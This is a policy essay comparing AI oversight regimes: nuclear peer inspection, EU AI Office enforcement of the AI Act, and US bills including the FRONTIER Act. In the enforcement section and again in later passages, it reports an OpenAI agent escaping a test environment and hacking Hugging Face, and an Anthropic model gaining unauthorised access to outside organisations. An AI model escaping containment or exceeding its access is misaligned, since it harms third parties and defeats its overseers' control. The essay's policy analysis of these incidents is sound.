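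### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The best evidence that companies can police one another on safety comes from nuclear power. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant, checking equipment and watching how people work. The institute then grades the plant from one to five.

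*Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that utilities took this seriously because they believed another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. Each therefore had a reason to worry about the worst performer. The institute kept its grades from the public but revealed them to the assembled chief executives, who did not want to look bad in front of their peers. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also contributed to the decline by tightening its rules in the same period.

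Peer pressure sometimes failed without NRC enforcement. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's directors that senior management was at fault, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988. Two sets of inspectors can also miss the same danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick. Neither the institute nor the NRC had noticed the damage, which had developed over several years.

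AI developers share some of the utilities' reasons to cooperate. One company's problem can quickly become another's, as when officials put pressure on OpenAI soon after restricting Anthropic's models. But most utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly and lost nothing by helping one another run their plants more safely. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival might learn how a model works. Full-time examiners employed by the standards body would therefore suit them better than visiting staff from competitors.

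In 2011, the commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster urged the oil industry, which had similar rivalries, to copy the nuclear institute. The commission warned against using the American Petroleum Institute because it lobbied for the industry, but oil companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety within that institute the same year. The signatories of the White House accord have no equivalent of the federal regulator that could stop offshore drilling, so a developer that ignores its auditor's criticism has less to fear than the managers of Peach Bottom did.

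## The European AI Office: a regulator inside the European Commission

The European AI Office in Brussels already has legal powers over the models of most of the companies that signed the White House accord. It supervises any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market in the European Union, wherever the company is based. It can demand documents, test a model and order its withdrawal. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. The Commission also proposes EU laws, supports European industry and negotiates trade agreements for the 27 member states. It created the Office by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which the Office enforces, entered into force that August.

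### How the AI Act divides supervision

Under the Act, national authorities supervise most uses of AI, and the Commission supervises the underlying models. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan among the "high-risk" uses. Each member state must appoint a market surveillance authority to check such systems once they are on sale. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). If a Spanish start-up builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, a Spanish authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. This means the 27 member states don't each have to hire experts to examine the same model.

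Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take almost four months on a machine performing a billion billion operations a second. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or adjust the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

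Systemic risk covers more than catastrophes. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

### Powers, fines and dates

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The Office can request information. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and the developer must give them access, including to source code. If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or recall it. It may first negotiate with the developer and make any promises legally binding, as the Commission does in competition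 cases.

The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the Act applies that figure to misleading answers about AI systems, not models. The rules and their maximum fines take effect at different times:

| Rules | Main enforcer | Apply from | Maximum fine |
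|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Labelling of deepfakes and chatbots | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
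| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Mostly national authorities | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | National authorities | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The scientific panel

The Commission has selected 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, for a scientific panel that advises the Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must identify the developer and set out the facts and reasons. The Office then informs a board of member-state representatives and may use its powers to request information or evaluate the model.

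An alert from the panel therefore gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model without first finding the developer's documents inadequate. But the Office does not have to act on an alert, just as the US Atomic Energy Commission did not have to follow its reactor experts' advice in 1956. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began.

### Why the Office is part of the Commission

Stix notes that the European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019. In June 2023, Parliament voted to make the AI Office an independent body with its own legal personality. That December, in the final negotiations over the Act, it accepted an office inside the Commission instead.

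One legal reason to prefer the Commission is *Meroni*, a 1958 case in which the EU's highest court ruled that European institutions may not hand wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. Deciding whether an unfamiliar risk justifies recalling a model takes a lot of discretion. Outside bodies can still hold some regulatory powers. The EU's securities agency has supervised credit rating agencies since 2011 and can fine them, and in 2014 the court upheld that agency's power to restrict some financial trades because the law had set precise conditions.

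The Commission could also set up an office faster on its own. It founded the Office within weeks of the political agreement on the Act. The EU's anti-money-laundering agency, by contrast, started work in July 2025, four years after the Commission proposed it.

The Commission's main argument for widening the Office's remit has been that it would make enforcement of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act more consistent. The Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms, and many of these now have AI built in. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that the Commission proposed, gives consistent enforcement as a reason for the change.

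### What this means for independence

The AI Act sets no fixed term, required qualifications or protection from removal for the Office's head, who is a Commission official and can be moved to another post by the Commission. The Act also gives the power to fine developers to the Commission as a whole, so the commissioners, who are its political leaders, make the final decision on fines.

Still, the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and no national leader can dismiss them. That is more protection than Congress can now give the head of an American regulator. But these rules do not separate the Office from the Commission's own interests, including trade. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a fine on Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner objected, according to press reports. It imposed the fine, €2.95 billion, later that week,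 and President Trump threatened to retaliate. The Commission did not give way, but the episode showed that trade officials can intervene in a decision to penalize a company for breaking the law.

The Office also both regulates AI and promotes it. The European Commission's organisation chart shows a unit for regulation and compliance and another for AI safety beside units called "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI for Societal Good". The first two police AI companies, while much of the rest of the Office encourages Europeans to develop and use AI. This resembles the Atomic Energy Commission after 1961, when safety staff had their own director but still answered to the commissioners who promoted reactors.

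The Office also depends on the Commission for money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put its budget at €46.5 million, less than half what Britain's testing institute started with. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge large platforms an annual supervision fee, but the AI Act has no such fee for model developers. The 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the Office without naming a sum.

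### Staffing against need

EU rules make it hard for the Office to recruit. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruits need EU citizenship, there is pressure to balance nationalities, and some candidates took other jobs while waiting months for an answer. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, at the end of July 2026.

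The Office has grown nonetheless. It had about 85 staff when Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for more than 200 to work on the AI Act alone. By 2026 it had more than 140 in all, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

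The number of people who enforce the rules matters more than the total. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the compliance and safety units together had 71 people in August 2026, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. If it fills them all, the two units will have about 111 people, a little over half of what Voss wanted and fewer than the 160 that the research group Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

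### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. The requests went to more than 30 companies and followed two tracks, one on safety and the other on copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Before the requests, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative.

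Christoph argued in May that questioning many companies at once would make supervision routine, whereas waiting for a scandal would make the Office look reactive. The Office soon had to both question companies and react to incidents. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models.

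The Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the companies could argue that it does not cover these incidents. But the exemption does not include testing in real-world conditions, and a developer that already sells a model with systemic risk has to keep it secure and report serious incidents. If the companies' argument succeeded, the Office would have little power over a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

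A second dispute concerns the code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information, which gives them a practical reason to sign.

Forkast reported that the Office had imposed no fines by early September. This is weak evidence about its resolve, because none of the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine within a year either.

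### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force in late July 2026, after Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, but it did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on models.

Under the Omnibus, the Office has also had sole responsibility since 2 August for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the model behind it. If OpenAI sold its own hiring tool, the Office would supervise that too, while the Spanish authority would still supervise the Spanish start-up's tool. National authorities also continue to supervise some of these systems, including those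 for critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

For these systems, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties on companies that do not cooperate. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, which makes a quiet political settlement harder. If a national authority suspects a breach and asks the Office to act, the Office has four months to explain what it plans to do or why it will not act.

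### Everyday and catastrophic harms under one law

So far, implementation has gone better for the rules on the most powerful models than for those on everyday uses. The Commission gave model developers guidelines, a code of practice and a template for describing their training data. Its guidelines on which uses count as high-risk were due in February 2026 but were still in draft at the end of July. Member states had to appoint their authorities by August 2025, yet in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. Some governments may have appointed an authority without appearing on the list, but the Omnibus attributes the postponement partly to delays in setting up national authorities.

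Different bodies handle the rules for AI models and the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay to the second set does not show that worry about catastrophes crowded out everyday harms. The rules for models needed one regulator and a few dozen companies, while the high-risk rules needed 27 governments, thousands of companies, and technical standards that were not ready. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the high-risk rules demand too much of companies and that the Omnibus merely bought time. Until those rules apply, people treated unfairly by a hiring system have to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

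Other EU laws have covered some everyday harms. In January 2026 the Commission used the Digital Services Act to investigate X after its Grok tool produced sexualised images of people, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus then banned AI systems that make such images without consent, effective 2 December.

The Office's attention may now shift towards everyday harms. The public can send it complaints about the chatbots it supervises, and national authorities can start the four-month clock, but nothing similar forces it to evaluate a model for dangers nobody has yet seen. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected it to begin with safety and security, and the summer's incidents kept attention there. In a quieter year, managers could move staff to complaints,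 much as Britain's Financial Services Authority let conduct work take time from bank supervision. The separate safety unit offers some protection, as long as the Commission does not reassign its posts.

### The case for an independent agency

An independent agency could have its own budget, funded partly by fees on developers, and a head who serves a fixed term. It would not promote AI or report to people who negotiate with Washington. If it decided against recalling an American model, outsiders would have less reason to suspect that tariffs had influenced the decision. In 2021, Stix thought the EU was likely to create an AI agency within ten years.

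A new agency would not solve every problem. EU agencies generally follow the same pay and nationality rules as the Commission, so lawmakers would have to write exceptions to help it compete for engineers. Representatives of national governments usually sit on an agency's management board, and governments have an interest in protecting their own countries' AI companies. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, partly out of concern for European developers such as Mistral. Moving the Office into an agency could also take years, during which it might lose recently recruited staff.

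Without creating a new agency, the Commission could move the compliance and safety units away from those that promote AI, and publish the safety unit's recommendations when commissioners reject them. Full independence would need a new law. Under the EU treaties only the Commission can formally propose one, so it would have to propose giving up its own powers.

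## Bills in the US Congress to create an AI regulator

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, but Congress has not passed a law comparable to the EU's rules for general-purpose models (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most detailed plan for a regulator is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would put a new Commerce Department official in charge of catastrophic risks from the largest models and leave most of the checking to licensed private auditors.

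None of the bills for an AI regulator had become law by early December 2026, and any not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*), so they will decide which bills come up next year. They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

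The table compares the FRONTIER Act with the draft it grew out of and with an older Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Hawley-Blumenthal bill (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Director of the testing centre, chosen by the commerce secretary | Under secretary for AI security, chosen by the commerce secretary | Energy secretary |
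| Location | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Energy Department |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main powers | Licensing of private auditors | Rules, licensing of private auditors, emergency orders | Compulsory testing programme |
| Money | $100 million a year | A fee that covers only the cost of registering developers | The department's ordinary budget |
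| State law | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides a narrower set of laws, with no end date | Left in place |

### From the June draft to the July bill

U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in early June. It ran to 269 pages and also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research. The draft would have given the government's existing testing centre a legal basis, authorised $100 million a year, about ten times the centre's budget, and granted special powers to hire experts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's most disputed feature, preemption, under which federal law would displace state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats'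 AI commission opposed the draft within hours.

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced only the part on frontier models, with narrower preemption. This won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, according to Capitol Releases. The shorter bill also left out the $100 million and the hiring powers needed to run the regulator, which partly explains why it was easier to support.

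### What the FRONTIER Act covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer.

The duties increase with the size of the company, measured over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model before or when it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
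- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for an annual audit of whether it did so.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the plan is good enough.

The third set of duties applies only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a company that had spent $20 billion on a powerful model but earned only $4 billion would be exempt. A well-funded laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research could easily be in this position.

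The regulator may raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would spare smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a model below 10²⁶ operations may eventually be as dangerous as today's largest. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, whereas the American regulator would have to ask Congress for a new law.

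The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The single-incident requirement excludes most everyday harm. For example, 100,000 separate frauds of $10,000 each would not count, even though they would total $1 billion.

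### A regulator created in a definition

The bill creates its regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in its list of definitions, which provides only that the official "shall be appointed by the Secretary". The bill sets no fixed term or required qualifications for the official and provides no staff or budget. The Senate would not vote on the appointment, although it confirms the under secretary of commerce who runs export controls.

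Within 180 days of the law's passage, the under secretary would nevertheless have to set minimum requirements for developers' plans, write the licensing rules for auditors, and define which changes to a model or plan trigger new duties. Each set of rules has to go through public comment, and White House reviewers could delay any of them. Even a new office with experienced staff would struggle to meet that deadline, and this one would start with no staff.

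Large developers would have to pay a registration fee that covers only the cost of registering them. Congress would have to fund everything else in the annual budget, or the commerce secretary would have to divert money from other work. FEMA's experience inside a large department suggests that funding requests can fare poorly when the secretary has other priorities.

*Trump v. Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect officials below the head of an agency from dismissal, so drafters could try to give the under secretary some protection. But this would be hard to defend in court for an official who writes binding rules for an industry, and the bill includes no such protection.

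### How independent verification would work

An independent verification organization is a licensed private auditor that checks an AI developer's safety measures. To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan explaining which tests it will use, how it will keep them up to date and what it will do when it finds a weakness. The under secretary must also find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

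A very large developer then hires one of these organizations and must give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including records on models used only internally. Including internal models covers a gap in Demis Hassabis's plan, which concentrates on models about to be released. At least every six months, the auditor sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

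In its explanation of the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can keep up with the companies they examine. They can also pay engineers more than the civil service does. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies. Perhaps five or six companies would be large enough to need an auditor, so an auditor that lost one client could lose a fifth of its market.

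The bill has some safeguards against lenient auditors. The under secretary would have to revoke an organization's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether the auditors were independent. But the bill would protect auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and the exception for wilful misconduct covers only deaths and serious injuries. Without some protection, most firms might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But protection this broad leaves the threat of losing the licence as nearly the only incentive for auditors to be careful.

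Auditors will also find it difficult to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, as the standard requires. Suppose a model brings $5 billion in benefits a year and has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model passes. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. No current test can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities. Auditors will probably judge instead whether the company's precautions look reasonable, which is useful but doesn't establish whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

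ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to its developer, which profits from releasing it. The use of auditors partly addresses this objection, but a developer can release a model without their approval, and the bill does not clearly require it to adopt their recommendations. A company could publish an auditor's critical report, explain why it disagreed and proceed anyway, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

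The timetable would also let an administration that disliked the auditing requirement postpone it indefinitely by licensing no auditors. Developers have a year to hire an auditor, starting when the under secretary licenses the first organization able to do the work. Congress could prevent this delay by setting a fallback date after which the under secretary would have to appoint qualified evaluators directly.

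### Emergency orders from the commerce secretary

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need the under secretary's agreement. An auditor that discovered such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making new findings. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a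 day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections, so a mistaken provisional order might cost a company six weeks of sales. But a court case could easily last longer than the emergency. Only final orders must be public, though Congress must receive a copy of each provisional order within three days.

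The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would replace improvised measures such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. But if officials cited foreign policy instead, the developer could enforce this limit only by persuading a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real motive.

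The arrangement leaves the final decision to the commerce secretary, whose department promotes American business. The secretary would face much the same choice as the commissioners in the Fermi 1 case, but about the flagship product of one of the country's most valuable companies.

### State laws and state offices

California and New York already have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office does not license or test models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million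 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, instead sets up an office in the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, from January 2027. Large developers must register with the office, help pay for it, and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $3 million for a repeated violation. The department has long examined powerful companies and charged them for the cost, but it will have to find its AI expertise elsewhere.

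The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California and New York laws and an Illinois law as targets. New York's office would therefore have little to do soon after it opened. The word "new" may lead to lawsuits, since a state could argue that duties already in force are not new.

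States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws. Their attorneys general could also receive federal incident reports and sue developers for violating the federal law. Trahan's office had defended a similar arrangement in the June draft as a way to avoid making the federal government "a single point of failure". Avoiding this matters more now that the president controls every federal regulator. However, a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold, so a US attorney general sympathetic to the developer could delay a state by suing first and proceeding slowly.

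The bill does not delay preemption, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety plans. Developers' duties under California law could therefore lapse well before the federal ones began. ARI objects that the preemption never ends. The June draft would have overridden more state laws, but only for three years, after which Congress would have had to decide whether to continue the federal system.

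### Trahan's revisions of November 2026

In November 2026, Trahan proposed revisions that address several of these criticisms. The Senate would confirm the head of the regulator, who could issue corrective orders. Federal law would become a minimum standard, leaving stricter state laws in force.

Senate confirmation would let senators publicly question a nominee's expertise and ties to the industry, but it would not protect the official from dismissal. The power to issue corrective orders would let the regulator act on problems that call for more than an auditor's criticism but less than an emergency suspension, as most safety problems do. If an auditor found that a company's defences against theft were weak, for instance, the regulator could order the company to improve them without having to claim that disaster was imminent.

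The change to state law is the most likely to divide the bill's supporters. Developers and many Republicans accept federal regulation partly to escape differing state rules, and a federal minimum would preserve those differences. But it would also keep state regulators at work if the federal regulator was slow, underfunded or ordered to do nothing.

### Other proposals

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for AI models above the threshold. The department's national laboratories design nuclear weapons, so it already has scientists with the clearances to test for the most sensitive dangers. Developers would have to take part in the programme before releasing a model, though the model would not have to pass the tests. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million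 a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and before then the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The department also promotes AI for scientific research, so moving the regulator there from Commerce would not remove the conflict between promoting AI and regulating it.

John Thune, the Republican who leads the Senate until January, supported a lighter approach in a 2023 bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Companies that used AI in critical areas would have certified their own compliance with Commerce Department standards. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2024, but it expired without a full Senate vote.

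Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in the other direction with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A department would have a cabinet secretary and a much larger claim on money and staff. The president would still choose and dismiss the secretary, so a ban in the law would bind a reluctant administration more firmly than powers left to the department's discretion.

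Anthropic circulated a narrower draft in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from political orders better than the FRONTIER Act would, but officials would have to prove the danger to a judge when they knew least about it. The draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

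### The case for and against a narrow mandate

Obernolte and his fellow Republican sponsor, Scott Franklin, defend the FRONTIER Act's narrow scope in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They want to focus on the few companies with the most advanced models rather than treat every AI developer alike. A regulator with one aim would also avoid the problem that Britain's Financial Services Authority had when its work on sales practices drew attention away from bank solvency. Complaints about biased hiring tools and misleading chatbots could not draw the AI regulator's staff away from preventing disasters.

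Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so it makes little sense to have them examine consumer complaints that a lawyer or an ordinary software engineer could handle. The narrow scope has also made agreement easier. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three original sponsors from each party, who might well have disagreed about discrimination or political speech.

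The objection is that nobody in the federal government would be responsible for the harms AI is already causing. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive companies and other agencies can apply existing laws, but none of them would see the confidential reports on how the models work. State attorneys general could see some of these reports, but the information in them would be chosen for its relevance to catastrophes. Voters' worries are also broader than the bill. In a letter to Senate leaders released on 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, listed lost entry-level jobs, rising energy bills and data centres' water use (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) predicts new legislation on data centres as well as AI systems.

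A narrow regulator may also miss evidence about the disasters it exists to prevent. The June draft required developers to report any failure of a model's safety measures as a critical incident. The July bill dropped this category, although it added cases in which a model deceives its developer. A company might therefore not have to report a failed safeguard if nobody was hurt and the company kept control of the model. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse, two years before Three Mile Island, was a harmless failure of this kind. Restoring the June wording would give the under secretary this evidence without adding consumer protection to the job.

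After the OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he was pressing for a committee vote in September. The incident would probably count as a loss of control under the bill's existing text, but only after the model had escaped.

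### The dispute over a Senate select committee

Senate Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, often temporarily. The committee can hold hearings and employ specialists, but it may not have the power to send bills to the full chamber. Hickenlooper took up the idea in his November letter, saying that a select committee could complement the existing committees and keep constant attention on AI.

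Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, replied with a different plan. Giella reports that he would form a bipartisan joint committee, give existing committees a stronger role in overseeing the industry, and move bipartisan bills through the Senate immediately. His priorities include mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also favours a committee from both chambers, mainly to deal with AI that automates AI research.

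A dedicated committee would give lawmakers some of the expertise they lack and reduce the number of committees a regulator answers to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would report emergency orders to four committees, two in each chamber, and the bill was referred to two House committees. But a new committee needs members, staff and an agreement about its powers, and the chairs of existing committees rarely give up jurisdiction willingly. If the new committee could not send bills to the floor, it might spend months on hearings while the committees that could act waited for its conclusions.

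Under the stronger version, the committee might end up promoting AI. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, also drawn from both chambers, used its sole charge of nuclear power to press for more reactors. An AI committee would be less likely to do this if the existing commerce and judiciary committees kept their own right to question the regulator.
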